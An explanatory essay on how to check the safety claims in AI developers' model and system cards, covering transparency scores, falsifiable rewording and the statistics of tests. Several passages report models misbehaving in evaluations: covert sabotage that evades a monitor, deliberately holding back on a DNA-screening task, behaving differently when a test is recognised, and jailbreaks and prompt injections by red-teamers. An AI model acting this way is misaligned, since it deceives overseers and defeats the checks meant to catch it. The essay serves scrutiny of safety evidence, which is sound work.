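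Wan and colleagues' *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) scored OpenAI on o3, Anthropic on Claude 4 and xAI on Grok 3. All three models have since had several successors, so the scores are already dated. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, wrote their own reports for the index. The researchers compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI, from public sources. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so some of the differences may reflect who wrote the report.

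Mamirov and colleagues scored xAI very differently, placing it among the leaders with Microsoft and Anthropic at about 80%, while most providers were below 60%. The results differ partly because they reviewed xAI's November 2025 card for Grok 4.1, while the transparency index used Grok 3. The criteria also differ. Mamirov and colleagues give nearly half of their points to safety topics, whereas 34 of the index's 100 indicators concern data, computing and other resources used to build the model.

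Their automatic scoring may also have produced scores that were too high. Campsie and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with any extensive documentation, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's score of 80% in 2025. Without a comparison against human scorers, nobody can tell how much, if at all, using language models as scorers inflated that figure.

The items on which Mamirov and colleagues deducted the most points were all about safety. Each is worth 4 points, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points per item. They lost 148 points (74%) for deception, 124 (62%) for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and 116 (58%) for child safety tests. These totals cover every provider in the sample, though the leading developers' cards now have long sections on deception.

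The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practices as well as disclosure. For the July edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas for nine companies. Each expert graded the companies in the areas they knew best, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

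Expert graders can recognise a weak test where a keyword search would find only the word "test". But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether the experts agreed. It also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, six days before Anthropic published its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The grades are most useful for identifying which companies have a record of disclosing little.

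### What a filled field can hide

A completeness score does not detect false statements. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. If a developer reports that its safeguards blocked 99% of attacks when they blocked 80%, every scoring method described here would give it full marks for that item.

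Vague statements can also earn credit. Chae and colleagues criticise safety sections that only warn that a model "may generate harmful content", with no test, no observed failure and no account of when the safeguards fail. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers, such as a warning not to use the model for medical diagnosis, in 89.2% of the limitations sections in the 100 most-downloaded models' cards. A disclaimer may protect the developer legally, but users can't learn from it how often the model is wrong. A three-level scale helps with this problem if scorers apply it strictly.

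Copied text is harder to spot. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) points out that developers who adapt an existing model often reuse its card. The original safety results may no longer hold, because further training can weaken a model's refusals. A scorer who sees a detailed section on jailbreaks will mark it as complete even if nobody tested the adapted model. A checker can find the original card and compare the results. If the numbers are identical, they probably describe the original model.

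Scoring can penalise developers for admitting gaps. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged in their smile-detector card that they had no results by skin type. A strict scorer would mark that item "absent", as if they had never raised it. A checker's list should therefore have a separate mark for gaps that the developer admits.

### Cards written by language models

Language models can now fill in a card from a developer's papers, web pages and code. This makes information easier to find, but a model that only reads existing documents cannot supply results from tests that nobody ran. People who did this work before had the same limitation. When one of Liang's co-authors wrote a full card in 40 minutes, nearly all of its content must have come from existing information.

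*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* describes a system that reorganises existing cards. To find cards long enough to test it on, the researchers took the 1,000 most popular of 944,178 models on Hugging Face. They had 176 left after removing cards in other languages, cards of adapted models and others that did not suit their purpose. Reorganising a card can raise its score under a template, because a scorer will find each item where the template places it, but it adds no evidence for the developer's claims.

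The completeness formula in *AdaQE-CG* (2026), which presents another system for generating cards, shows how large the effect can be. A missing field scores 0 and a field that does not apply scores 1. Any other field scores 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, for low, medium, high or certain confidence in its content. The card's score is the average over all fields.

Suppose a card has ten fields. The developer has filled in four with certainty and left six blank, for a score of 0.4. A language model then writes low-confidence answers for three of the blank fields and marks the other three as not applicable. The total is now 4 + 0.75 + 3 = 7.75, so the score nearly doubles to 0.775 without any new evidence about the model the card describes. The formula also gives "not applicable" four times as much credit as a low-confidence answer, even when the field does apply.

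*MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate cards, rates the cards on faithfulness, relevance, accuracy, consistency and usefulness. The consistency rating should catch a card that contradicts itself. But if the developer's paper overstates a result, a generated card can repeat the overstatement and still be faithful and consistent.

Automation adds evidence when the software measures something. Liang and colleagues found that tools for training models had apparently written 542 of the 639 environmental sections in their sample. Such software can record how long training took and estimate the emissions, so these sections may be more reliable than a developer's guess. When a card looks machine-written, a checker should find out whether the software measured the result or only summarised a document.

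### Whether rankings make developers disclose more

Supporters of completeness scores can fairly reply that a missing item is itself a finding, because it is one of the few facts about a card that outsiders can establish without trusting the developer. It also gives them a precise question to ask, as the missing tiers did in OpenAI's case. They first have to search related documents, such as Google's safety reports. Even if the result isn't there, the developer may have run the test without publishing it.

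Rankings may also push companies to publish more. The average score in the transparency index rose from 37 in the 2023 edition to 58 in the 2024 edition, when the researchers began asking companies to submit reports. That year the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and some set up internal processes to prepare their reports. This is good evidence that they responded to the researchers' direct requests, but it is less clear that the ranking itself had an effect.

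The average fell back to about 41 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from changes to the scoring, because Wan and colleagues revised many of the indicators and added companies that they had not scored before. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Wan and colleagues suggest that the large frontier developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. This would explain why the five that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. But some companies do not seem to mind a low rank. xAI scored 14 in the 2025 transparency index. In 2026 it failed for the first time to return the Future of Life Institute's survey and dropped from fourth to seventh place.

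Pressure about one specific gap may work better than a general ranking. Online platforms have long relied on a few classifiers to find new images of child sexual abuse, but the makers of these classifiers published almost nothing about how well they worked, and researchers had publicly called for evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI released such a classifier with a model card that included evaluation results. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), including Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal, welcomed this as a rare move in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. They argue that users of such a system now have the information they need to use it well and improve it, but they do not show that the public calls caused OpenAI to act.

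## Turning a card's statements into claims that could be shown false

A completeness score gives credit for a safety statement whether or not it could be shown false. To go further, a checker has to work out what evidence would contradict each statement, which requires no access to the model. This is best done before looking at the results, because people tend to read a vague sentence in whatever way the results support. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers fix their main outcomes beforehand and choose measures and baselines that match the claim.

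### The parts of a checkable claim

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. True claims can be falsifiable, so the term is not a criticism. For example, "This bridge can carry 40 tonnes" is falsifiable because the bridge might collapse under a 40-tonne lorry. No test result would contradict "We take safety seriously", so that claim is not falsifiable.

Many statements in cards fall somewhere between these two. In 2025, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* criticised OpenAI for stating without justification that its models did not meaningfully help novices create biological threats. Even with a justification, readers would not know what would count against the statement, because OpenAI could always call an awkward result too small to be meaningful. A checker can pin down a statement like this by writing out five things:

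- Model and setting: the version, the reasoning level, the tools, and which safeguards were on.
- Quantity: what someone would measure, such as the share of steps in a laboratory procedure that novices get right.
- Threshold: how large a result is too large.
- Conditions: who the novices are, how long they have, and whom they are compared with.
- Refuting result: the finding that would show the claim to be false.

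With invented numbers, the claim might become: "Novices who use the final model for 16 hours with its safeguards off get at most 10 percentage points more of the steps right than novices with only a search engine." If a trial found a difference of 25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 14 to 36, it would refute the claim, because the whole interval is above 10. An interval from 2 to 8 would support the claim. An interval from 2 to 22 would neither support nor refute it, and a developer that reported such a result as "no meaningful help" would be overstating it.

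The testable version is narrower than the original claim. Novices who fail at one procedure in 16 hours might manage another, or succeed if given a month. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence there is that the test supports the claim. A checker should therefore keep the original sentence next to the rewritten one, so that a developer does not get credit for the broad claim by passing the narrow test.

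*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) adds two useful items to the list: how the harm would come about, and what the developer will do if the result is unfavorable. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 helps with the second because it groups most tests of dangerous abilities by the threshold they help to assess, and puts others under "Additional informational assessments". A bad result in one of these additional tests may not affect the model's rating.

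### Which kinds of statement can fail

Most statements in a card belong to one of five kinds.

| Kind | Example | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The recall of Google's face detector differs by less than 3% between skin tones | A larger gap on the same benchmarks |
| Comparison with an earlier model | Mythos 5.1 does at least as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | A test in the set on which it does clearly worse |
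| Judgment of risk | Anthropic considers the risk from misaligned models to be low | No single result, but evidence against one of the reasons would weaken it |
| Description of process | SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release | Dated records, or an account from someone who took part |
| Intention | OpenAI will publish test results for its major releases | Nothing yet; later, a major release without them |

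A true comparison can offer little reassurance. If 40% of jailbreak attempts succeed against a new model and 50% succeeded against the old one, the developer can truthfully report an improvement, so the checker needs to look for the rate itself. Descriptions of how a model was tested have a similar weakness, since experts may have tested it exactly as described and found serious faults.

A statement of intent can be shown false only if it specifies an action and a date. Samadi examined OpenAI's commitment, in its Preparedness Framework, to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for each major deployment. The passage scored 61 out of 100 in Samadi's own scheme, partly because OpenAI largely decides which deployments are major and how much to redact. The score measures how clearly OpenAI documented the commitment, so it would not change if OpenAI later broke it.

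No number of clean tests can prove a claim that something never happens, although one counterexample refutes it. If 1,000 attempts to make a model reveal dangerous information all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), or about 3,000 successes in a million similar attempts. A checker should therefore rewrite "never" as a maximum rate.

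Some claims that a model lacks a property have no obvious rate to measure. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Position*, point out that AI governance frameworks now ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, while the usual tests show only what the model does. Testers can refute the claim that a model has no hidden objectives by catching it pursuing one. If they see nothing, the model may have no such objective, or the tests may never have given it a reason to act on one.

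### Who could obtain the evidence

Nobody outside the company may be able to test even a precise claim. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 reports how often the model's awareness of being tested affected its choices. An automated investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

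This claim specifies a model, a quantity and a threshold, so Anthropic could find out that its figure was wrong. Customers can't check the figure themselves because repeating the measurement requires access to the model's internal activity. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction. Readers therefore can't tell from the 43% whether the model would behave worse when it believed a situation was real, which is what they most need to know.

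Invited testers can refute claims that customers can't. SecureBio could find the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's own refusals only because OpenAI had supplied a version with the biology classifiers turned off. SecureBio also had an unreleased version with no biological safeguards.

Next to each claim, the checker should write who could obtain evidence that would refute it: any reader, a paying customer, an invited tester, a regulator or only the developer. If only the developer could, outsiders have to take the claim on trust, however exact it is.

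### The 74 claims in the GPT-5 card

Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026), in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, went through the whole of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card in this way. The card was published in August 2025 and is about 60 pages long. The researchers counted as a claim any statement that the model had or lacked an ability, or that OpenAI had dealt with a threat.

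Two annotators, an expert in AI safety and an expert in machine learning, collected the claims. They settled the list with a third expert, in requirements and safety-critical systems, in about ten hours of meetings over three weeks. They found 74 claims. They then worked backwards from each claim to the requirement OpenAI seemed to be trying to meet and merged similar requirements, leaving 22.

The 74 claims were very unevenly spread. Of these, 29 (39%) concerned chemical and biological ability, and 23 of those had no bearing on any other requirement. Fairness and support for multiple languages had one claim each. Some unevenness makes sense, because a biological weapon could do far more damage than a poor translation. But a reader who cares mainly about fairness gets almost nothing from the card, despite its length.

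Khuu and colleagues worded seven of the 22 requirements so that GPT-5 only has to do better than earlier models, or at least no worse. These seven cover jailbreaks, hallucinations and deception, among other subjects. OpenAI could meet all seven with a model that was still unsafe.

Another requirement was that GPT-5 "shall include ongoing research and evaluation" of signs of emotional dependency and psychological distress in users. Khuu and colleagues found no evidence for this in the card, because OpenAI was describing research it planned to do. OpenAI could have made the statement checkable by naming a measure and a date for the first results. The subject was urgent. Later that month, a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a 16-year-old to take his own life.

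The 22 requirements are the researchers' interpretation, and OpenAI might not accept all of them. One is "GPT-5 shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", which is odd because OpenAI's framework tracks self-improvement as a danger. The researchers suggest interviewing the cards' writers to find out whether they agree. Khuu and colleagues don't report how often the two annotators agreed before the meetings, but they published their material with each claim linked to the original text, so others can redo the count.

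### Drawing the argument

To see how OpenAI supported its claims, Khuu and colleagues drew justification diagrams, which connect each conclusion to the method and evidence behind it. The fairness diagram starts with the evidence, GPT-5's result on BBQ, a public set of questions that test for social bias. An arrow leads from that result to the strategy, "Benchmarking model biases", and another leads from the strategy to the conclusion, "GPT-5 is fair", so both depend on the BBQ result for support.

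The top box in the diagram goes well beyond the bottom one. OpenAI did not define fairness in the card or explain which aspects of it mattered. Other researchers have found that BBQ needs different questions for Korea, where the common prejudices are different. The evidence could support a claim such as "GPT-5 scores at least 90% on BBQ" (an invented figure), which outsiders could test. To show that "GPT-5 is fair", OpenAI would need further evidence or a much narrower definition of fairness.

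The diagram for chemical and biological ability is much larger and has a branch for each. The chemical branch rests on one assessment against a threshold and on the claim that the safeguards work. The biological branch relies on the same safeguards but adds three strategies about how much the model helps people with dangerous biology. OpenAI therefore gives a fuller justification for biology than for chemistry, although it discusses both dangers under one heading.

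Half of the evidence in the larger diagram concerns the safeguards, and both branches depend on them, so if the safeguards failed, the case for both would weaken. Khuu and colleagues also worded the requirement as "little to no" chemical or biological ability, but evidence that a classifier blocks dangerous requests can't show that the model lacks the ability to answer them.

A checker should split a claim that covers both a model and its safeguards into two. The first is about what the model can do with its safeguards off, and a tester could refute it by getting expert-level help from the model in that state. The second is about how often people get past the safeguards, and a tester could refute it with enough successful attacks. If the two stay combined, a developer can answer doubts about either the model or the safeguards by pointing to the other.

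A pencil sketch is enough for most claims. For example, one strategy in the diagram is to evaluate how much GPT-5 helps experts with biology, and the evidence below it is that OpenAI has a special model for trusted experts. Seeing the two together makes it obvious that the existence of a special model does not measure how much help anyone gets.

### Larger counts of supported claims

Two studies for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) graded claims from many documents. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale aligned with policy guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

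| Grade | All claims | Safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| In between | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Unsubstantiated | 20.1% | 28.1% |

The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. Mahule's results therefore don't measure the system cards of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which are much longer and may do better or worse. HELM's reports also come from evaluators, who have less reason than a developer to make a model look good.

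Mahule gives a 95% interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims. This is almost exactly the interval for 412 independent claims, but the claims came from only 92 documents, and those in the same document are likely to be of similar quality. The real uncertainty is probably larger. The abstract doesn't give the number of safety claims. The smallest number that fits both percentages is 57, which would make the 26.3% equal to 15 claims, with an interval from about 17% to 39%.

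The interval doesn't account for uncertainty in the grading. Mahule's abstract does not define the three grades, name the graders or report how often they agreed. If a benchmark score has no published method, a strict grader might call it unsubstantiated, while a lenient one might give it the middle grade. The finding that safety claims have weaker support than other claims is plausible and fits the thin safety sections that other researchers have found on Hugging Face, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

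In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether someone could verify a developer's claim using only what the developer released with it. Of 61 claims from 16 documents by 12 developers, 21%, or about 13, could be verified this way. Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept, and with so few claims the true share could easily be anywhere from 13% to 33%. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and no access to what an outsider would need to evaluate the claim. A checker can fix the wording, but the developer has to supply the missing test details and access.

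### Rewriting sentences from current cards

In its September card, Anthropic writes that across its internal tests Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "meet or exceed the cybersecurity performance of Claude Mythos 5". This could mean on every test or on average. The test setup also matters, because the earlier Fable 5 handed many cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. A testable version, with an invented margin, would be: "With the cybersecurity classifiers off, and with the same tools and number of attempts, Mythos 5.1 scores no more than 2 percentage points below Mythos 5 on any test in the set."

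A single clearly larger drop would refute the new version. Any reader can look for one in the scores Anthropic publishes for both models, but an outsider could rerun the tests only with access to both models without their safeguards.

OpenAI writes in its card for GPT-6 Astra that, with "the right tools and access", the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". One convincing demonstration would strongly support this claim, but a failed attempt would do little to refute it, because OpenAI could reply that the tester had the wrong tools.

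A testable version, again with invented numbers, would be: "With its safeguards off, $1,000 of computing per target and no human help after the first instruction, GPT-6 Astra produces a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in at least 5 of 20 named, fully updated systems." Success on four or fewer would refute it. Only invited testers could run the test, because publishing exploits for unfixed flaws would be dangerous. Refuting the claim would not necessarily overturn the model's "Critical" rating, because a model has to meet only one of OpenAI's alternative conditions for that rating.

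A month earlier, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had said that the company "cannot rule out" critical abilities in the model. The precaution was sensible, but the statement describes OpenAI's evidence, so outsiders could not refute it by testing the model and finding nothing. They could ask what result would have let OpenAI rule the abilities out. If no result would have done so, the tests could not have led OpenAI to a lower rating.

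### Claims that rest on expert judgment

Some people will object that much of safety can't be reduced to pass marks. Experts deciding whether to release a model must weigh test results, incidents, safeguards and likely attackers, and no formula combines them. A fixed mark can also do harm, because a developer may aim for the mark and neglect the danger it was supposed to represent. *Don't Trust the Process* argues that verifiability can even undermine accountability. Samadi also warns that a company could mention every item on an audit checklist without producing better evidence.

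The objection holds for pass marks, but a judgment can still be tested against evidence. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a poor test, because even if the chance were 10% a year, which most people would call intolerable, there would be a 59% chance of five years passing without one. A checker has to examine the reasons for the judgment instead.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its argument about misaligned models easier to test by dividing it into eight numbered claims. The first is "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning abilities they could use without being noticed. This claim is a judgment and contains no number, but a test that revealed such an ability would still be direct evidence against it.

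The third claim is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. It is supported by four weaker claims, each that such misalignment is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, these can strongly support the third claim if they are independent. But if models behave better whenever they notice a test, that could weaken several of the four at once, so a checker should ask which of them depend on the same assumption.

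In September, specific evidence led Anthropic to stop calling the risk from misaligned models "very low." It could make its risk rating easier to check by saying in advance what would change it again. It could write, for example, "We will raise the rating if a model in ordinary use evades our monitoring and we learn of it only from someone outside the company." Experts would still have to decide how far to raise it.

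The August report lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes. By November, Anthropic's measure of test awareness had risen from 35% for Mythos 5.1 to 43% for Mythos 5.2. A checker could ask Anthropic how high that share would have to go before the company changed its rating.

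## Judging whether the reported tests support the claim

Once a checker has put a claim into testable form, the next step is to compare it with the tests in the card. A developer can report a test accurately and still draw a conclusion that the test can't support. For each reported test, it is worth asking:

- What did the test measure, and why does that stand for the danger?
- Which version of the model did the testers use, and with which safeguards?
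- How hard did they try to bring out the most the model could do?
- What did they compare the score with: people, an earlier model, or nothing?
- Did they fix the pass mark before they saw the result?
- How many trials did they run?
- Could the model have seen the test during training, or could it tell that someone was testing it?

A low score on a test of dangerous ability may mean that the model is safe or that the test was weak, and a reader can't tell which without answers to most of these questions.

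### A standard for reporting tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for describing such tests in a card. They first consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological dangers, not trials with people or red-teaming.

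| Group | What the card should give |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger the test bears on; results that would rule the ability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and scoring | Number and type of questions; who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | Exact model version; safeguards switched on; prompts, tools and other efforts to raise the score |
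| Performance | Average or best scores; number of runs; uncertainty; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were and how they did, or why there was none |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion; what would have shown it false; time allowed for studying the results before release; notable disagreements |

If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the card. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM grades the reporting, not the test, so a developer could get full marks for a clear description of a bad test.

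*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to score three cards from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed at the time. OpenAI's o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its biology tests. For their best-described tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 card met 11 of 23 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro card met 5 of 19.

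All three cards failed to meet the same seven criteria. None included sample questions, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

The three scorers all helped write STREAM, and they accept that others might score some items differently. They sent their judgments to the companies for comment before finalizing them. The cards are now old, and Reed and colleagues' impression was that reporting was already becoming more detailed, so the scores are weak evidence about current cards. The list of missing items is still a good guide to what to look for.

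### What the test measured, and on which model

Small changes to a test can alter what it measures. OpenAI tested o3 on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later gave both models a harder format, in which they had to pick out every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 then scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

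The easier format may have been too easy to separate the two models. Someone who read only the card would have concluded that o3 was no better than the other model at a potentially dangerous skill. SecureBio published its recommended format after the card came out, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that scores might be hitting a ceiling. It did clearly explain its changes to another biology test, ProtocolQA.

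Sometimes a reader can't tell what a test measured. The Opus 4 card gives results for a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but includes no sample question. The questions could test knowledge of textbook facts, or they could require the model to plan several steps of an attack. Correct answers to the second kind would be much stronger evidence of danger. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed.

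A score reported for one model can also include another model's work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, but in 20.9% of the trials a safeguard switched to the older Opus 4.8, which finished the task. The score is fair for someone buying Fable 5, but it doesn't measure the underlying model, which scored 88% without the switching. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, outside testers had to search the logs of Anthropic's coding tool to separate the two models' answers.

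### How hard the testers tried

A developer that claims a model lacks a dangerous ability needs to show that its testers made a serious effort to find that ability. In SHADE-Arena, a test of sabotage, the model has to complete a harmful task alongside an ordinary one without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, because it kept mentioning the harmful task in that reasoning.

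Anthropic then ran an automated search for a better prompt and found one that steered the model away from mentioning the harmful task. The success rate rose to 9.2%. The rate was 14.4% when the reasoning was hidden from the monitor. If Anthropic had stopped after the first test, the card would have seemed to give strong evidence that Mythos 5 couldn't carry out covert sabotage. The 9.2% figure is still a lower limit, since somebody may find a better prompt.

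A model may hold back during a test. Anthropic had another model read 2,440 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities, and a researcher examined the nine most suspicious. In two of them, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had trained not to refuse, wrote in its reasoning that it should not try too hard to get DNA fragments past safety screening. Anthropic thinks this had little effect on its conclusions, partly because several of its most important biology tests involved harmless tasks that gave the model no reason to hold back. That is a good reason to trust the results of those tests, but a weaker reason to trust the result of the screening test.

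### Baselines and pass marks

Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology and chemistry scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better, but not whether any of the models was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from the research behind the tests. Gemini outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison on the virology test favors Gemini, because the experts took it in a harder format than Gemini did.

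A human baseline can also be too small to be useful. In one of Anthropic's trials, seven chemists with doctorates worked with Mythos 5 and three worked with only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model gave significant help compared with the internet alone, but one unusually weak or strong chemist in a comparison group of three could change the result a lot.

The baseline for a task on designing RNA sequences is much better, because it comes from 57 people at the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology. They had up to three hours, while Mythos 5 had two hours of tool use, and the same company graded both on the same scale. Anthropic set its threshold at the score that a quarter of these people exceeded, and Mythos 5 beat it.

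A developer that sets its pass mark after seeing the score can always pass. For the RNA task, Anthropic found new measures that better distinguished recent models, but it still applied its pass marks to the old measures for consistency with earlier cards. This made it harder to adjust the marks to suit Mythos 5.

A fixed threshold is of little use if passing or failing it has no consequences. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one but 0.77 on the other, slightly below its predecessor's 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps the graders rewarded, and doesn't treat it as a real decline in ability. This is the cautious interpretation, but it means that a model can score below the threshold because its answers are short.

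Another pass mark has become too easy. To meet it, a model must do better than a simple use of an older program at predicting which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble. Every Claude model tested since Sonnet 4.6 has passed. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, its threshold for help with new weapons, mainly because the model was weak at original ideas and strategic judgment. These reasons may be sound, but readers can't work out from the pass marks how much better the model would have had to do to reach CB-2. Reed and colleagues recommend that developers say in advance which results would suggest a higher risk than expected, even if they don't commit to acting on those results.

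### What a clean result proves

Suppose a developer sends a model 300 independent harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The result is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below about 1% (the 95% upper bound), but it cannot rule out a rate just under that.

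A failure rate of 1% would mean 100,000 failures across ten million similar requests. When a test produces no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. To bring that bound down to one in a million, the developer would need three million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent, and in practice they often aren't. Anthropic tested whether hidden instructions on web pages could hijack Mythos 5 in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts per scenario. With updated safeguards, no attack succeeded. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.23%. But an attack that fails once in a scenario is likely to fail there again, and counting each scenario only once gives a bound of about 2.3%. The right figure is probably in between.

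Small samples also make it hard to show that two models are equally capable. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 matched the earlier Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, which it fully compromised in 6 of 10 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 10 runs from about 26% to 88%, so this test could miss a large difference between the two models.

### Attackers who adapt

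These upper bounds assume that future requests will resemble the test requests. That may be reasonable for ordinary users who stumble on a failure, but attackers search for failures, drop whatever doesn't work and repeat whatever does. A wording that gets past the safeguards might come up once in ten million random requests, but if someone posts it online, everyone who copies it may succeed.

Attackers can raise their chance of success simply by making more attempts. When Gray Swan, a security company, tested how well Mythos 5 resists prompt injection, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed was 4.8%.

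The results of testing Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards depended heavily on who was attacking. In a private bug bounty, participants made 2,000 submissions without one successful jailbreak, which would give an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate per submission. The UK institute's red-teamers then tested the launch version and within a few hours had a jailbreak that got it to answer single questions about finding and exploiting security flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not yet make it reliably finish long tasks.

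Anthropic reports both results and explains some of the difference. Bounty participants had no API access, so they could not automate their attacks much, and they could not go back to an earlier point in the conversation after the safeguards blocked them. The UK institute warns that its testing time doesn't measure how strong these safeguards are compared with others.

Anthropic also wrote that it expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The UK result is hard to reconcile with this expectation, unless Anthropic meant only jailbreaks that unlock most tasks or that work throughout a long attack.

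The 0% result in the browser test has a similar weakness. Anthropic developed the updated safeguards after seeing attacks succeed in that test, and does not describe letting the attackers rework their attacks against the new version. The result shows that the safeguards stop the attacks in the test set, but an attacker who knows about the safeguards will try something else. When a developer reports that no attacks succeeded, a checker should find out how long the attackers had, which tools they could use, and whether they could try again after the developer's last change.

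### Tests the model has seen or can recognise

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, can make a model look more or less safe than it is, depending on the test. It inflates scores on a test of dangerous knowledge, which weakens a claim that the model has high ability but not a claim that it has low ability. But a contaminated test of refusals can make the model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned to refuse those particular requests.

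A test that has never been public gives the best protection against contamination. The RNA and virus-shell tasks use unpublished data for this reason. Anthropic says it did not train on the same prompts or detailed scenarios that it used in its alignment tests, except where it marks otherwise. Outsiders cannot confirm this from the card, but Anthropic has at least denied a specific problem, which a developer that says nothing about contamination has not done.

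A model may recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the test before. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a hospital system was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner with no pharmacist on duty. Mythos 5 decided to alert someone, but in its reasoning it called the scenario "a classic agentic safety test" and tried to work out the correct behaviour for the test. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in a real hospital.

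Models don't always mention such suspicions. The UK institute found that Mythos 5 never said it might be in a test during the institute's main evaluation of safety research. But when the institute showed the model a real transcript alongside an artificial copy and asked which was real, the model chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its silence in the main evaluation therefore doesn't show that it believed the situation was real.

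To find out whether awareness of being tested changes how the model behaves, Anthropic weakened the internal activity it had linked to that awareness and reran 200 scenarios. One of its three methods clearly reduced talk of testing and increased misbehaviour, while the other two had smaller or less consistent effects. Anthropic concludes that test awareness is unlikely to be hiding extremely bad behaviour in the kinds of situation it tested. The experiment supports this conclusion, but it also suggests that the ordinary scores somewhat overstate how well the model behaves.

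A model could also escape detection by misbehaving very rarely. If it did so once in 10,000 tasks, 300 tests would miss it 97% of the time. To check whether models can do this on purpose, Anthropic told them to take a harmless action 1% of the time. None of the models took the action in 4,000 tries unless they had a source of randomness or detailed advice on how to create one. This is some reassurance about deliberate rare misbehaviour, but not about rare mistakes.

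### Regressions under a reassuring headline

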